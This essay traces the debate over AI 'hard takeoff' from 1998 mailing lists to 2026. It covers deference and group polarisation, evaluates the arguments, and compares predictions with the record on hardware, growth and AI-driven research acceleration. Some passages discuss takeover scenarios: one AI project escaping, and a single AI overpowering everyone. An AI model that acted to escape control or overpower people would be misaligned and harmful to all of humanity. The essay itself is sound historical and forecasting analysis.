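People who can't check a claim themselves often judge it by who is making it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how this affects scientific credit. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. One physicist said that when he was young, others got the credit for things he had also worked out, and that once he was famous, he suspected he was getting credit for other people's work. Merton named the effect after the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who already have plenty receive more.

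Merton also suggested that fame affects which ideas people notice. One study he cited found that any one chemist reads only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a familiar name can determine whether a paper gets read. He admitted that the evidence for this was indirect.

LessWrong readers came across Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" in a series of old posts that was part of a project to reread Yudkowsky. Hanson's scenario contradicted Yudkowsky's, so in this case Yudkowsky's greater fame drew attention to an opposing view.

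Deference to formal rank would have favoured the sceptics in 1998, because several of the people who disagreed with the teenage Yudkowsky were established writers or academics. Vinge expected a hard takeoff and had enough standing to set the agenda, but most of the commenters criticised him.

By the 2010s Yudkowsky had a great deal of standing within the community. Another person who replied to Clarke, under the name Emrik, had read Yudkowsky's collected essays in 2014 and 2015. The argument about unfriendly AI made sense to Emrik, who was still "mostly deferring to Eliezer on it" after noticing how much smarter Yudkowsky was on these subjects. Tomasik described much the same thing. But Emrik was writing about the danger of AI rather than the speed of takeoff, and the two of them are not a random sample, because people who have never noticed that they defer to anyone don't write about it.

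Clarke suspected that most people who reported a timeline had not worked one out, and that everything the community knew on the subject might come from the same ten or so people. If so, listeners would become overconfident by counting one opinion many times. Suppose an expert is right 70% of the time on such questions, and ten people repeat her view. A listener who mistakes the ten for independent experts, each as reliable as she is, would put the odds that the view is correct at (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, when they are still 7 to 3. Agranov and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier laboratory experiment, in which four people at a time made choices after seeing those of previous groups. The participants misread the earlier choices so badly that they would have done much better to ignore them.

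Clarke also invited readers to take a survey. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next.

The 91 respondents had chosen to take part, and some may have wanted to believe they had formed their views independently. One later admitted that their "inside view" had come at least as much from picking up the beliefs of people around them as from weighing evidence. The survey still shows that respondents deferred mostly to a few people. It does not show that they deferred to a single position on takeoff, because Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent the previous autumn disagreeing about it. The survey was also too late to show whom people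 on SL4 had trusted.

Deference may not be visible in an archive, even when people give reasons. Emrik pointed out that someone who hears "AI is N years away because XYZ technical reasons" may think the reasons persuaded them when they were an excuse to trust the speaker. A message repeating an argument about seed AI could therefore come from someone who would have accepted almost any argument from Yudkowsky.

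Open appeals to authority are easier to spot, and both sides made them in the disputes over takeoff. Hanson cited Lenat, economists and a panel of AI researchers, and Goertzel listed well-known futurists who rejected the Scary Idea. On the other side, people connected with the institute told Goertzel to read the site.

Some people also reject a view because of who holds it. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Clarke, called this "anti-deference". He suggested, for example, that when a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says current methods can't produce general AI, people in AI safety might expect it even sooner. The LessWrong reader who took Goertzel no more seriously than a young earth creationist was doing something similar. That remark is probably the clearest case in these disputes of someone using a person's reputation instead of an argument, but it is weak evidence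 of how others on the site reasoned.

### Discussion among people who already agree

When most members of a group lean the same way, discussion usually makes the group's average opinion more extreme. Psychologists call this group polarisation and have two main explanations for it. People may compare themselves with the others and want to be at least as firmly on the popular side, or they may hear more new arguments for that side than against it.

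An invented example shows how the second explanation works. Five people each know two arguments for a hard takeoff and one against, and no two of them know the same argument. After they share everything, each knows ten arguments for and five against, so the balance in favour has grown from one to five. Everybody has become more confident without deferring to anyone. The result is different in a group of four, again with no arguments in common, where two people know two arguments for and one against, and the other two know one for and two against. After they talk, all four know six arguments on each side, so their views converge in the middle.

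*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups made up of two camps of similar size. The camps moved much closer together, whereas they should have moved further apart if people were mainly comparing themselves with their own side. The usual polarisation also appeared, but it was small by comparison. The camps converged less on topics that were popular for discussion, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments.

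This helps explain why Hanson and Yudkowsky did not move closer together in 2008. They had been arguing for ten years, and each knew most of what the other would say. The audience at Jane Street was probably less familiar with the subject, and it was almost evenly split. If the people missing from the second vote had become undecided, the vote would be a modest example of two camps moving towards the middle, but those people may just have left.

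SL4 and the institute's office are better places to look for polarisation, because people there probably heard more arguments for a hard takeoff than against one. Detecting it would require records of what ordinary members thought when they arrived and a year or two later, but hardly any of them left both.

Repetition can itself make people's views more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member discussed an issue and how often they heard others discuss it. People who stated their views more often became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. An archive is a good place to check for this effect because it keeps every repetition.

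Yudkowsky repeated the case for a hard takeoff more often than anyone else in this history, but his claims about its speed became, if anything, more cautious. He grew more confident that AI would be dangerous, but that confidence applied to both fast and slow takeoffs.

Groups don't always polarise. Sunstein (2000) notes that the political scientist James Fishkin's discussion groups did not polarise systematically, and attributes this to their briefing materials, which set out claims from different sides. The online reading group for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was somewhat similar, since its guide set out objections alongside his argument.

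### When everyone reads everything

A mailing list sends every message to every subscriber, which seems an ideal way to share information. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in 2007 that so much contact can do harm. His paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, reports computer simulations in which a community was sometimes more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who have to choose between two drugs:

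1. The old drug works 50% of the time, and every doctor knows this. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each doctor starts with a random opinion and prescribes the drug that seems better.
3. The doctors then revise their opinions, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
4. They repeat this many times. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug learn anything about it, so if they all go back to the old one, the inquiry ends with the wrong answer.

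A doctor who tries the new drug on 1,000 patients has about a 46% chance of seeing it work for fewer than half of them. If everyone sees everyone's results, one unlucky run can lead the whole community to give up on the drug. If each doctor hears from only two others, somebody will probably keep using it long enough to learn that it is better, but the community will take longer to agree.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with success rates for the better option of up to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials and networks of 4 to 100 people. They found that limited contact helped only when there were few researchers, little data and a tiny difference between the options. Otherwise it only slowed the researchers down. Misleading results are rarer when the difference is larger. If the new drug worked 55% of the time, the chance of a misleading batch of 1,000 trials would drop from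 46% to less than one in a thousand.

Limiting contact is one of several ways to keep a community from settling too early. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares it with others, including changing the community's size and how strongly people hold their initial beliefs. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) finds that even among perfectly rational people, a denser network can make a group either better or worse at pooling what it knows.

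The takeoff debate had few participants, hardly any data, and options that were hard to tell apart, which are the conditions that make dense contact risky. Goertzel wanted to learn how AI develops by building it in stages, which his critics thought reckless. If they had persuaded him and everyone like him, the result would have been roughly like doctors giving up on the new drug. Nobody would have gathered evidence about whether AI improves gradually, and people's belief in a hard takeoff would have kept them from testing it.

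That did not happen. Goertzel carried on, and companies and universities built AI without consulting the mailing list. The argument was also still going more than twenty years after 1998. Zollman later found that stubborn people can protect a community in much the same way as limited contact, because they keep pursuing an unpopular option while others are still learning. The takeoff debate always had stubborn people, but the model applies to it only loosely, because the list members had no results to share and exchanged arguments, whereas Zollman's doctors exchange data.

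### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles, proposed that people's certainty about a piece of knowledge depends on how far they are from the work that produced it. The people who produce it see its weak points and have some doubts. People who use it and are committed to it, but did not produce it, doubt it least. Outsiders who reject the whole enterprise doubt it most. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

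The argument for a hard takeoff came mainly from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky, so they are its producers in this sense. The institute's supporters would be the committed users and most academics the outsiders. Several people who had built AI systems, among them Hall, Hanson and Goertzel, had more doubts about a sudden takeoff than the supporters did, but building AI programs did not make them producers of the argument.

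If they are the producers, the evidence fits only partly. Yudkowsky's longer pieces of 1998 contain doubts that a follower could easily miss, and the "hard takeoff fans" whom Jones imagined had none. But Jones also remembered Yudkowsky describing doubters as "in denial", which suggests that he didn't have more doubts than his readers.

Myanna Lahsen found similar problems among scientists who build and use climate models. Producers and users were hard to tell apart, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. Both findings apply to Yudkowsky's arguments, which Shulman and Goetz read and also worked on. Shulman wrote equations, and Goetz found a gap that Yudkowsky had missed.

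### Words that spread further than the belief

The vocabulary of hard takeoff spread to people who did not believe one would happen. Jones used the term "hard takeoff" when asking for alternatives, and Hanson and Tomasik both wrote about "foom" while arguing against it.

This influenced which questions people asked, but not how they answered them. In 2003, for example, Hibbard explained his forecast using Goertzel's distinction between hard and soft takeoffs. Someone who counted the archived messages containing "hard takeoff" or "foom" would include many sceptics, and could easily overestimate how many people expected a hard takeoff.

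### Public disagreement and Hanson's standing

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes simulated communities whose members tend to go along with the people around them. Stated opinions are especially uninformative in a star-shaped network, where everyone is linked to one central person. SL4 was a little like a star, because Yudkowsky was its best-known member and could ban people. If subscribers kept their doubts to themselves, the archive makes them look more united than they were.

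A lot of disagreement was public, although some people probably did keep quiet, particularly after Loosemore's removal. Goertzel and Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky on his own list, and Goetz and others questioned his conclusions in comments on his Overcoming Bias posts. Some LessWrong readers praised Hanson's performance at Jane Street, although others could vote their comments down. Grace became a visiting fellow at the institute despite doubting a hard takeoff. This suggests that these people didn't fear the consequences of dissent.

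Hanson also complicates any simple account of deference. He was a professor of economics and had started the blog where the 2008 debate took place. If readers had followed the person with the highest formal standing, most should have come to doubt a local takeoff, and there is no sign that they did. They may have deferred to Yudkowsky instead, since he wrote for them almost every day and many admired him. Nobody polled them at the time, so it is impossible to say how many deferred to either man and how many thought one of them had the better argument.

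The best record of opinions before and after a debate comes from the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Readers in Harth's LessWrong poll moved clearly towards Yudkowsky, while Metaculus forecasters moved only slightly in the same direction. Harth asked readers which man they agreed with, which invites people to think about whom they trust, whereas Metaculus asked for the probability of an event. The larger move on LessWrong might therefore reflect loyalty to Yudkowsky, though the scales are too different to be sure. Alexander, by contrast, named an argument that had persuaded him, Christiano's reply about chimpanzees.

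## Argument and evidence: were the reasons good, and how the predictions fared

Alexander seems to have been persuaded on the merits, but people who met the arguments outside the community are better evidence that the arguments mattered. Turing, Good, Solomonoff and Vinge had each published some version of the idea before Yudkowsky wrote about it. They were not fully independent, since Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, but none of them got the idea from the community's mailing lists. Chalmers, who had already made his name in another field, thought the premises plausible enough to defend in a philosophy journal.

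Persuasion would also explain why Yudkowsky weakened his claims about speed over fifteen years of objections. He would have had little reason to do so if his followers had simply deferred to him. Tomasik, who did defer to Yudkowsky, later changed his mind because of an argument.

The people who knew the arguments best disagreed about how fast takeoff would be. Hanson, More, Goertzel, Bostrom and Chalmers all took seriously the idea that machines could become far more intelligent than people, but only Bostrom came close to Yudkowsky's view of how quickly it would happen. Good arguments can explain why all five took superintelligence seriously, but they explain belief in hard takeoff less well, unless something kept the other careful readers from seeing how strong the arguments for it were.

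### Explaining true and false beliefs alike

The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor's symmetry principle, set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), holds that the same kinds of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones. Bloor argued against the habit of assuming that people who turned out to be right had followed the evidence, while those who turned out to be wrong had conformed. Under his principle, a historian who traces belief in phrenology to the ambitions of the phrenologists should also ask what the anatomists who rejected it stood to gain.

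The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this ignores the difference good reasons make. If a student believes a theorem because she has followed the proof, the proof explains her belief, and a social cause adds nothing. Laudan wanted sociologists to explain only the beliefs that people's reasons could not explain. One reply is that the student also needed teachers to show her what counts as a proof, and that people with different training find different arguments convincing.

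Good evidence could explain why people in 1998 believed in a hard takeoff, and a historian can check how good the evidence was without knowing whether one will happen. The outcome itself can't explain their belief, since later events cannot cause earlier beliefs. Laudan's objection is therefore a reason to judge the arguments before looking for social causes. Under Bloor's principle, the sceptics' motives should be examined too. Goertzel's research would have been reckless if an AI could take off from below human level, and Hanson belonged to a profession that studies how knowledge spreads between firms. That doesn't make either of them wrong, just as the institute's need for a purpose didn't make Yudkowsky wrong.

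### What a reader of 1998 or 2008 had to go on

Some premises had solid support. An ordinary processor in 1998 ran through hundreds of millions of cycles a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times a second. Anyone can also copy a program exactly. A machine with human abilities would therefore probably have large advantages over people from the start. There was also no good reason to think the human brain was the best possible design.

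The evidence on how quickly a machine would pass through the range of human ability was mixed. The comparison with chimpanzees suggested that small changes to a brain could matter a great deal, while progress in computer chess suggested a slower passage. The program Mac Hack was playing amateurs in tournaments in 1967, and no computer beat Kasparov in a match until thirty years later. People made all the improvements to chess programs, so this is weak evidence about a machine that improves itself, but it is evidence against the human range being very narrow.

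The most important premise, that each improvement would make the next one at least as easy to find, was also the weakest. The available cases were evidence against it. EURISKO had stalled, and better design tools had not sped up Moore's law. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can compile itself and run faster as a result, but repeating the process gains nothing. Yudkowsky thought the decisive factor was whether a program understood its own design, and none of these programs did, so they didn't refute him. But he had only analogies and his own picture of an AI that nobody had built. His claim that an AI would master code before language and Goertzel's claim that it wouldn't were also guesses.

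A local hard takeoff also required several things to be true at once. Suppose there were four: an AI could redesign itself, the returns stayed high, it did not have to wait long for chips or experiments, and its rivals could not keep up. The table shows the chance that all four are true if they are equally likely and independent.

| Confidence in each condition | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
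| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |

This sort of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely. The conditions are not really independent, because an AI that was very good at redesigning itself would also be harder to catch up with. A local hard takeoff could also have happened by other routes, such as a sudden increase in hardware. Still, a reader would have needed to be about 90% sure of each condition to think a local hard takeoff clearly more likely than not, and nothing known in 1998 justified that much confidence in the returns.

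Hanson's estimate of under 1% for the chance that a single AI could overpower everyone also looks too confident. In 2008 he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue. If a single AI could overpower everyone only in that case, his estimate implies that the chance of it happening if the series ended was below 4%, or below 2% using the higher figure. That is a confident estimate for a situation in which his main guide to the future would already have failed.

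A neutral reader should probably have given a hard takeoff a probability between 5% and about 33%. This is a rough judgement, but the 10% median in Müller and Bostrom's survey falls inside the range. A reader in 2008 had clearer arguments than one in 1998 but hardly any new evidence, so ten years of debate should not have made anyone much more certain.

### Early predictions against the record

The next table compares some of the more specific predictions with events up to late 2026. The columns are rough, since Good said little about how long a takeoff would last and Goertzel was somewhere in the middle.

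| Question | Expected an explosion | Expected something slower or less local | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | Good: probably before 2001. Yudkowsky (2002): 2005 to 2020. Vinge: 2005 to 2030 | Hibbard (2003): perhaps decades away | Good and Yudkowsky were too early; Vinge's range is still open |
| How much hardware? | Yudkowsky (2000): perhaps less than he had thought | Hall: one of the ten or so largest supercomputers | Far more than a small group could afford |
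| Who builds it? | Yudkowsky: a small private team | Oxford conference (2011): more likely industry, universities or the military | Large companies |
| Does one project escape? | Yudkowsky: yes | Hanson and Sandberg: no | Not so far |
| What kind of AI? | Yudkowsky: a seed AI that rewrites its code | Hanson: brain emulations | Neither |
| Which skills first? | Yudkowsky: code before language | Goertzel: language before code. Hall: truck drivers before programmers | Language, then code; programming before truck driving |
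| Growth before superintelligence? | Yudkowsky (2021): little change | Christiano: enormous change | Little change so far |

Vinge's dates were the most accurate among people who expected an intelligence explosion, although his prediction that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023 was probably too early.

Hardware mattered far more than most people on SL4 expected. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. That is ten thousand times as many as Goertzel had hoped a human-level AI might need, and it would have reached the level at which Hibbard wanted regulation to start. Developers train their models on many thousands of these chips.

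In 1965, Good doubted that anyone would pay a hundred billion dollars to simulate a brain. Prices have risen about tenfold since then, and American companies now spend the equivalent of that sum on data centres and the equipment inside them about every fifteen months, though they spread it over many machines. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, put this spending at roughly $840 billion a year. In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects a total of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway boom.

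This settles who could afford to build advanced AI, but not whether one builder will leave the others behind. The evidence on that mostly favours Hanson so far. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had pulled ahead after 2024 and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had since caught up and taken the lead. Hanson had expected information to leak between competitors. But the companies are now trying hard to prevent leaks, and Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about what happens once an AI can do the research itself.

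### Growth before superintelligence

More, Hanson and Christiano all expected AI to spread through the economy. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres had stayed on its earlier trend. He estimated that the extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it.

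The extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by then, but Furman assumed that companies imported three-quarters of what they bought, and imports don't add to American output. He also warned that this was only one model. More importantly for takeoff, the simulation covers the effects of spending on AI, not of using it. Furman left productivity out, and described the signs of any gain as "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists came to much the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had older causes. They did most of their analysis in June.

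Christiano's slow takeoff requires the world economy to grow by about 19% a year for four years. Furman's larger figure is less than 0.3 percentage points a year since mid-2024, and it covers only one country. So far, growth looks more like Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast, in which it stays ordinary until the end, than like Christiano's. It also fits More's 1998 example of office computers. Christiano could still be right if growth rises sharply before AI gets out of control.

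### AI improving AI

Researchers can now measure the process that Good described, though every measurement so far covers only part of it. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from 1% in March. It also reported that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and that none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic calculated the share led by Claude from its own models' ratings. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three figures that companies should publish.

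Claude's share of the work rose quickly, from 1% to 26% in five months, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, the work would have taken 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people lead.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's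 version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might help other developers.

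A rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who noted that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, on three of its four measures. The fourth, from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, rose in a straight line throughout. If nostalgebraist is right, much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from an ordinary human invention and is weak evidence of a loop.

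OpenAI's figures show the sharpest change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the measurements for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. The score, log-perplexity, is lower for better predictions. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. If the logarithm is the natural one, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and by about 14% a year after it.

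Several things make this weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks:

- The score leaves out later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of the progress in that period must have come from elsewhere.
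- People may have caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once and caught up on hardware.
- Broader measures don't show it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of overall ability have no matching break, and that METR has only a hypothesis about why.

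METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

Inventing something new is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which AI agents looked for a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments, but the best agent achieved only 15% of the method's gain. The test covered only one method, so another might have given a different result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended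 AI research* presents two case studies that support the same conclusion. The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results.

AI took on its share of the research over months, alongside the staff of a large company. This is closer to the project full of copied researchers that Shulman imagined in 2008 than to the seed AI of 1998. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August.

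Hanson's view that better tools only keep pace with harder problems also looks weaker than it did, if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. Another of his remarks from 1998, that history's sharp breaks are in the rate of growth rather than the level, has fared better, since the accelerations of 2024, 2025 and 2026 are all changes in slope.

### Scoring the gradualists

The gradualists were right about large companies and close rivals, but they made some bad predictions. Hanson expected brain emulations to be the first human-level machines, and nobody has emulated a human brain. He also admired CYC, whose knowledge was entered by hand, whereas today's models pick up everyday facts by learning to predict text. This partly supports his belief that an AI needs a great deal of accumulated knowledge, though he was wrong about how the AI would acquire it.

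Yudkowsky was no closer to predicting how AI would be built. He had imagined programmers who understood their AI's architecture in detail, whereas Pachocki describes modern training as "much simpler and less interpretable" than a set of techniques designed for particular abilities. Companies did not build either man's favoured kind of machine, which is a reason to be wary of takeoff forecasts that depend on a particular design.

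Goertzel was right that AIs would handle human language before they could drastically redesign themselves, but they learned it by reading, not by growing up among people as his proposed robot toddlers would have. Yudkowsky was right that code would suit them. Programming was one of the first skilled jobs in which AI became really useful, contrary to Hall's expectation.

### Predictions that nobody can score yet

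The main question, how long a takeoff lasts, is still open. Nobody agrees on when a takeoff begins, because AI already surpasses most people at some tasks and falls well short of good researchers at others. Models have spent several years within the human range at writing and programming, which counts against the idea that a machine would pass through that range almost at once. But Yudkowsky also said in 1998 that an AI might stall until it understood its own architecture well enough to redesign it. Today's systems could be in such a stall, so the delay doesn't refute him.

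More's objection that a fast mind must wait for its experiments is also unsettled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded from the Anthropic assessment that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the tightest bottlenecks, but another could still appear later, when AI researchers have more ideas than they have computing power to test.

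Hanson's prediction that the economy will double every week to every month also can't be tested yet, nor can Christiano's about the order of the doublings. Evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that one AI will end up overpowering everyone can only build up slowly, over years in which powerful AIs exist and none of them does this.

### Successful predictions and good reasons

Some of these predictions will eventually come true, but that alone won't show that the people who made them reasoned well. They may have been lucky. If 64 people each answer six yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right. Dozens of people made predictions about AI on the lists and blogs, and readers remember the successful ones. The people Gaensbauer questioned in 2018 were also right, but almost none of them could explain why.

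Someone who gave a hard takeoff a 20% chance in 1998 made a reasonable estimate from the evidence available then, whether or not one eventually happens.

A prediction can also come true for reasons its author did not give. Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on growth because regulators and voters would get in the way. Growth has changed little, but Furman and Carollo and colleagues point to imports and light use of AI instead. In 2003 Hibbard thought that intelligent machines could be decades away because nobody knew how to connect words to the senses. They took about two decades, but the language models that arrived had learned about the world from text rather than through the senses.
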